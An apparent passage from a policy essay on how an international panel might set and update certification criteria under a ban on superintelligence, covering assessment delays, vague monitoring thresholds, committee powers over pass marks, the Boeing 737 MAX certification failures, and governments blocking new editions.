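If governments requested the criteria in January 2027 and the panel took as long as the 1.5°C report did, the criteria would appear in November 2029. The ban would stay in place until then. If the next edition took another two years, the evidence behind the first would be 29 months old when it was replaced, and at a four-month doubling rate models could handle tasks about 150 times as long. Any benchmark named in the criteria would probably have stopped being useful by then, so the panel would have to leave the choice of tests to the committee.

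Governments that can't agree on whether monitoring must meet a 95% or 99% threshold may settle for requiring that it be "adequate." The committee would then decide what counts as adequate, and governments could say they had never agreed to its decision. The IPCC has also had trouble with vague language. The InterAcademy Council found that some AR4 authors attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute.

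A committee allowed to change the pass mark could lower it without asking governments, much as WHO's panel lowered the benefit it required from COVID-19 drugs. If the committee can't change it, a pass mark that proves too low stays in force until the next edition. A reasonable compromise would let the committee raise the pass mark but never lower it.

A faster assessment can end up judging a new system by old criteria. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. It left much of the checking to Boeing employees and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI developer would also have reason to present a new design as a small change to a certified one. Detailed rules on what a certificate covers and when to reopen an assessment would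 help, but the committee would still need its own experts to recognise when a change was large.

A government that benefits from the existing criteria could refuse to approve a new edition. If the criteria expired on a fixed date, no new certificates could be issued until governments agreed on a replacement, so a government that wanted the ban to last could block the new edition. Under a ban on superintelligence, expiry is the safer choice because the resulting delay would postpone benefits without reducing safety.

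The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. If the United States refused to approve the criteria, as it refused to endorse the AI safety report, other countries could only keep uncertified American systems out of their own markets. That might persuade a company that wanted to sell there, but it would matter less to a government that wanted superintelligence for its own use.
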